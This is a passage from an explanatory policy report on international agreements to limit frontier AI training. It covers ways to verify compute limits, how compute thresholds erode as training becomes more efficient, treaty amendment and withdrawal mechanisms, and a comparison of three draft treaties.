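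These results are promising, but the test conditions were easy. Kimpson used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than leading models, and did not test the detector against an opponent who adapts to it. If the initial recordings of permitted work are faulty, the system can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. At the test's false alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips before acting.

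### Checks built into chips

Some recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data secret while the chip works on it and produces a signed record of the code that ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of such techniques by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on data they kept hidden from one another. Harack thinks this could work at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

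Other proposals would add new functions to chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues want hardware that limits how much training a chip can do or that stops working without a current licence, but they accept that it is not ready. Harack and colleagues expect that designing new chips and producing enough of them to matter would take several years.

Trust may take even longer to build, because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer can't be sure it has no hidden functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A treaty that required every chip to have a remote off switch would add to this suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

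A cryptographic proof would show that a computation followed the rules, without revealing the data or requiring anyone to trust the chip. In 2023 Shavit judged such proofs far too inefficient for frontier training, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still lists seven open problems that hinder practical use.

### Whether a model in use meets the conditions

A treaty might allow companies to release a model only after it passes certain tests, or only with filters against dangerous requests. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that treats checking such conditions as part of verification, along with confirming how developers trained a system and what it can do. Inspectors could test the model in a neutral data centre, then use its hash to confirm that customers are getting the same model.

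These checks would prove only that the model had passed the tests. Baker and colleagues point out that current tests measure dangerous abilities imperfectly, and that writing technical rules that make AI safer is a separate, unsolved problem. The checks would also cover only large services. Shavit warns that people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on ordinary computers. Inspectors might confirm how a company serves a model to millions of customers, but not that nobody else was using a copy.

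### Military uses and secrets

Large data centres fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. As Shavit notes, beneficial and harmful models take the same hardware to train, and at most their code and data differ.

A treaty that banned every training run above a certain amount of computation would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. Port inspectors could similarly check an oil tanker's equipment without knowing what it had discharged at sea. But the ban would cover useful models along with dangerous ones. A treaty that allowed large civilian runs and banned military ones would cost the economy less but would require inspectors to check the code and data.

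Neutral data centres and confidential computing are meant to make those deeper checks acceptable. If they expose fewer secrets and are just as likely to detect cheating, a state that would refuse ordinary inspections might still agree to be checked. Harack suggests that a state could use such tools to show that its civilian data centres were doing no military work. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive sites. Inspectors there would learn little about anything else, which is why states tolerated inspections of nuclear plants.

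Military data centres are the hardest case. A treaty that exempted them, as the Council of Europe convention exempts national defence, would leave out the sites that rivals fear most. In their study of earlier treaties, Wasil and colleagues predict that how much openness states accept on AI will depend on how dangerous they think it is. If they are right, better tools will make inspections politically easier to accept, but a government that sees little danger will still refuse them.

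### Time and money

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which kinds of agreement governments could verify straight away and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
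| Detecting AI emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They think engineers might be able to design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but they say the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale are unknown. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

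There are far fewer estimates of what a full verification system would cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends more than €150 million a year on nuclear verification. Even a system ten times as expensive would cost little compared with what the largest American technology companies are investing in data centres. Slower computing, idle chips and lost secrets would probably be bigger drawbacks than the expense. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because the five years of serious effort required seem to have barely begun, judging by a test on one chip and a device that has not been built.

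### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

Harack and colleagues reach their optimistic conclusion under deliberately harsh assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that armies use AI for their most secret work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that cheats could probably get around the hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

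Many sceptics start from the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. She reports the objections that AI is digital and hard to detect, has uses throughout the economy and changes quickly. She still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

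Koopmanschap and Barten, who favour an agreement, make the sceptics' most specific argument. A forbidden training run needs fewer chips as training becomes more efficient, and it can use chips scattered across sites if training can run over slower connections. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before other checks do. Shavit had already conceded that his design is useful only while the most dangerous models require very large training runs.

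The optimists are more convincing about data centres that inspectors already know of than about undeclared ones, because inspectors can monitor each chip at a known site, however small it is. Harack and colleagues rely partly on satellites and intelligence to find undeclared sites, but these would be hard to detect that way if training spread across small sites, as they assume.

Starting a chip register early would ease this problem. If every new chip were registered, governments would have to search only for chips sold before the register began. A million untraced chips are about 5% of the current world total, and would be 2.5% once registered production had doubled that total. More efficient training would make the problem worse, because whoever held the untraced chips could do more with them.

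## Whether a binding rule could keep up with AI

Critics object that states take years to negotiate a treaty while AI changes in months. Most draft agreements limit the computation used to train a model. Because training is becoming more efficient, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, which would weaken the limit even if inspectors enforced it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that the best models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months, which would still mean an eightfold rise in a year.

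Arms treaties have often taken years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. But governments can move quickly when their leaders want a result. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the ban took effect that October. They had already spent five years trying to agree on a wider ban, so they knew one another's positions well. Even a quickly negotiated treaty could go out of date soon after it took effect.

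### How a compute threshold ages

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 3 in its calculation but cites a newer estimate of 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10, and individual cases ranging from 2 to 400, by a method it describes as "quite unreliable".

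Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and efficiency improves threefold a year. After one year, a run at the limit would produce a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train today. After five years, or sooner if efficiency improved faster, a developer could legally train a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's safety law.

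| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁶ achieve today |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Lowering the limit each year would preserve its original effect, but inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 chips would take about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold improvement each year, they could train an equally capable model in 67 days.

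A fixed limit on the size of training runs would still slow AI down. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, rounded down to 10 in the paper. Once developers reached the limit, they could no longer use cheaper hardware or higher spending to make a training run larger, so growth would fall from about tenfold a year to threefold.

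According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured improvement in AI efficiency may come from growing computing budgets rather than a steady flow of new ideas. Two changes, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the gains from 2017 to 2023, and both help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a cap on computing would also slow efficiency gains, and a low threshold would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests.

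The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would make general AI models more capable, and it limits larger permitted training runs to methods on an approved list. They point out that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Barnett also thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Such limits would make the treaty much more burdensome, because governments would have to monitor what scientists work on as well as where chips are.

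### How treaties change their own rules

Negotiators usually put lists and numbers that will need revision in an annex, which the parties can change more easily than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change that the executive council recommends takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If one does, a conference of all the parties decides. The parties first changed the convention's lists of chemicals after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed on the additions in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI developers could do three times as much with the same compute each year, a fixed compute threshold would become about twelve times weaker over the same length of time.

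The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting its parties use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. An adjustment needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. It then binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Panels of experts review the science, technology and costs at least every four years, so governments have a common set of facts when they meet. In practice the parties have settled adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made holding out less useful.

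Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Governments added HFCs this way at Kigali. An AI treaty could divide its rules similarly, letting states lower the compute threshold by vote but requiring an amendment to cover a new kind of AI that needed few specialised chips.

Faster procedures do not help when governments disagree about the aim. The shipping convention that the Net-Zero Framework would amend has one of the fastest amendment procedures. Once adopted, an amendment takes effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. The framework stalled anyway because its supporters could not get it adopted.

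### Fixed terms and the right to leave

States can also limit how long a treaty lasts. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments unsure how a treaty's benefits and burdens will be divided prefer a limited term and a chance to renegotiate, unless renegotiating would be too difficult. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, but Italy and West Germany were unsure how it would affect them and pressed for a fixed term. The parties settled on 25 years and in 1995 extended the treaty indefinitely.

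Many treaties also let a party leave early if it gives notice. Arms treaties often require the party to state that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it decides for itself whether they have.

| Treaty | Length | Notice | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
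| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2001 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, 2019 and 2025 |

Notice of withdrawal gives the other parties time to respond, but their response may not work. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Many states still do not accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, any party's notice ended the limits for all five, as Japan's did.

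Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause may end it at any time if they all agree. One party may leave on its own only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

A party may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty, but the test is strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential reason for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited new environmental knowledge, among other things, and the court held that such developments were not completely unforeseen. A government that wanted to leave an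 AI treaty because the technology had changed would face the same difficulty, since everyone expects AI to change.

### Three draft agreements

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty that would halt the development of more capable AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a conditional treaty that would allow training above a threshold under close oversight, with a pause if public auditors judged the risk unacceptable. It also summarises a lighter 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify that governments regulate their own civilian developers properly.

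| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Open to all, led by the United States and China | Must include the United States and China | States that meet the standards |
| **Threshold** | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | AI safety institutes would set it | 10²⁴ operations suggested, with licences above it |
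| **Body in charge** | Technical body under a US–Chinese council | Network of national AI safety institutes | International AI Organisation |
| **Adjustment** | Emergency changes for 30 days, longer if the council agrees | The institutes revise the threshold | The organisation develops the standards |
| **Exit** | 12 months' notice, and the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | No clause listed | Uncertified states lose trade in AI products |

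The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues could respond to a discovery within a day, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. Because a fixed threshold weakens by itself, a government that wanted looser limits would only have to refuse to lower it. A treaty could instead cut the threshold by two-thirds each year unless the council agreed to stop, much as the Montreal Protocol scheduled its cuts in advance.

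The two council members could also amend the treaty for everyone. This would be faster than waiting for ratifications, but other states would have to accept whatever rules Washington and Beijing later agreed on. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries a say in each adjustment. Countries such as France and India might hesitate to join a treaty that gave them less say.

Scholefield and colleagues would leave more to technical experts by letting the institutes update their tests and the threshold without a new treaty. Their review cites one recommendation that governments revise thresholds every couple of months and another that they do so at least once a year. But the institutes would be basing decisions worth billions of dollars on tests that, as the British institute has said, cannot certify a system as safe. China also had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers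 had identified five Chinese bodies doing similar work.

Trager and colleagues' proposal needs the least agreement on details, because each government would write its own rules to meet the common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, a measure like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. It would do little about military AI, which it leaves out.

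The exit clause in Scher and colleagues' draft is unusually strict. During the notice period, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters or send them abroad. If it later seemed to be developing superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with cyber attacks or military strikes on its data centres. A government leaving because it feared falling behind would have little reason to give up its chips, so the clause depends on the threat of attack. The clause might also discourage states from joining.

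### When to relax the limits

Researchers have written much more about imposing limits on AI than about lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps training computation, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap.

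Above all, he wants a condition that tracks the real danger. It should also leave governments enough control that they will join, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. No candidate does well on all four:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify, but developers could spend the waiting time preparing for a rush.
- **A period without AI accidents** would say little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.
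- **Approval by a council of experts** could track the danger better, but governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter.
- **A joint international AI project** would reduce competition, but a state whose participation was required could keep the limits in place by refusing to take part.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and settling the terms for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those terms, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

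Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He considers a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The members need to be free to respond before it is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave them bound while the outsider caught up. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Allison Nau's study of 86 agreements, so most of those agreements require longer notice. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

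Four months' notice suits a member worried about outsiders, but it gives the others little protection from a member that leaves, because that state already has data centres. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could pass 10²⁴ operations about seven hours after its notice expired. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months to allow time to remove the chips. A lower threshold would also shorten the notice that Finke's reasoning allows, since a smaller data centre takes less time to build.

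Finke's five-year term has a similar weakness. A government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposal and then refuse an extension. He suggests that agreement by only some of the parties might be enough, but the other states would still have to persuade the United States and China to stay.

### A detailed treaty now or a framework first

Barnett argues for acting early because some changes would be almost impossible to undo. Governments could later reverse a refusal to accept inspections or a company's political influence, but they would struggle to undo a discovery that made training cheaper, or to prove that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. Nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, and a treaty made after it existed would have to control far more computers than one made before, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train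 but only a few to run.

Supporters of a framework convention start from the premise that governments agree on little. As Scholefield and colleagues report, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue that one broad treaty with later protocols would avoid a patchwork of separate AI treaties and let governments make precise commitments where they are ready to. To keep the treaty from becoming too vague, they would list the planned protocols and their deadlines at the start, and set up the institution and its verification methods at once.

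The delay between a framework agreement and a detailed protocol could weaken a rule on AI. Governments took two and a half years to get from the ozone framework to the Montreal Protocol. Over that period, threefold yearly gains in efficiency would weaken a compute threshold about sixteenfold. Governments adopted the first climate protocol more than five years after the climate convention, and it took another seven to enter into force. But a detailed treaty will remain a draft until the United States and China want it, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither does yet.

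The two sides agree more on what to do first. Barnett's immediate proposals are to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor them, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route from transparency to their full treaty. A framework could make chip registration and reporting binding from the start and leave the threshold to an annex. Governments could agree to register chips without first agreeing on which models are dangerous, and they would need the register to enforce almost any threshold they chose later.
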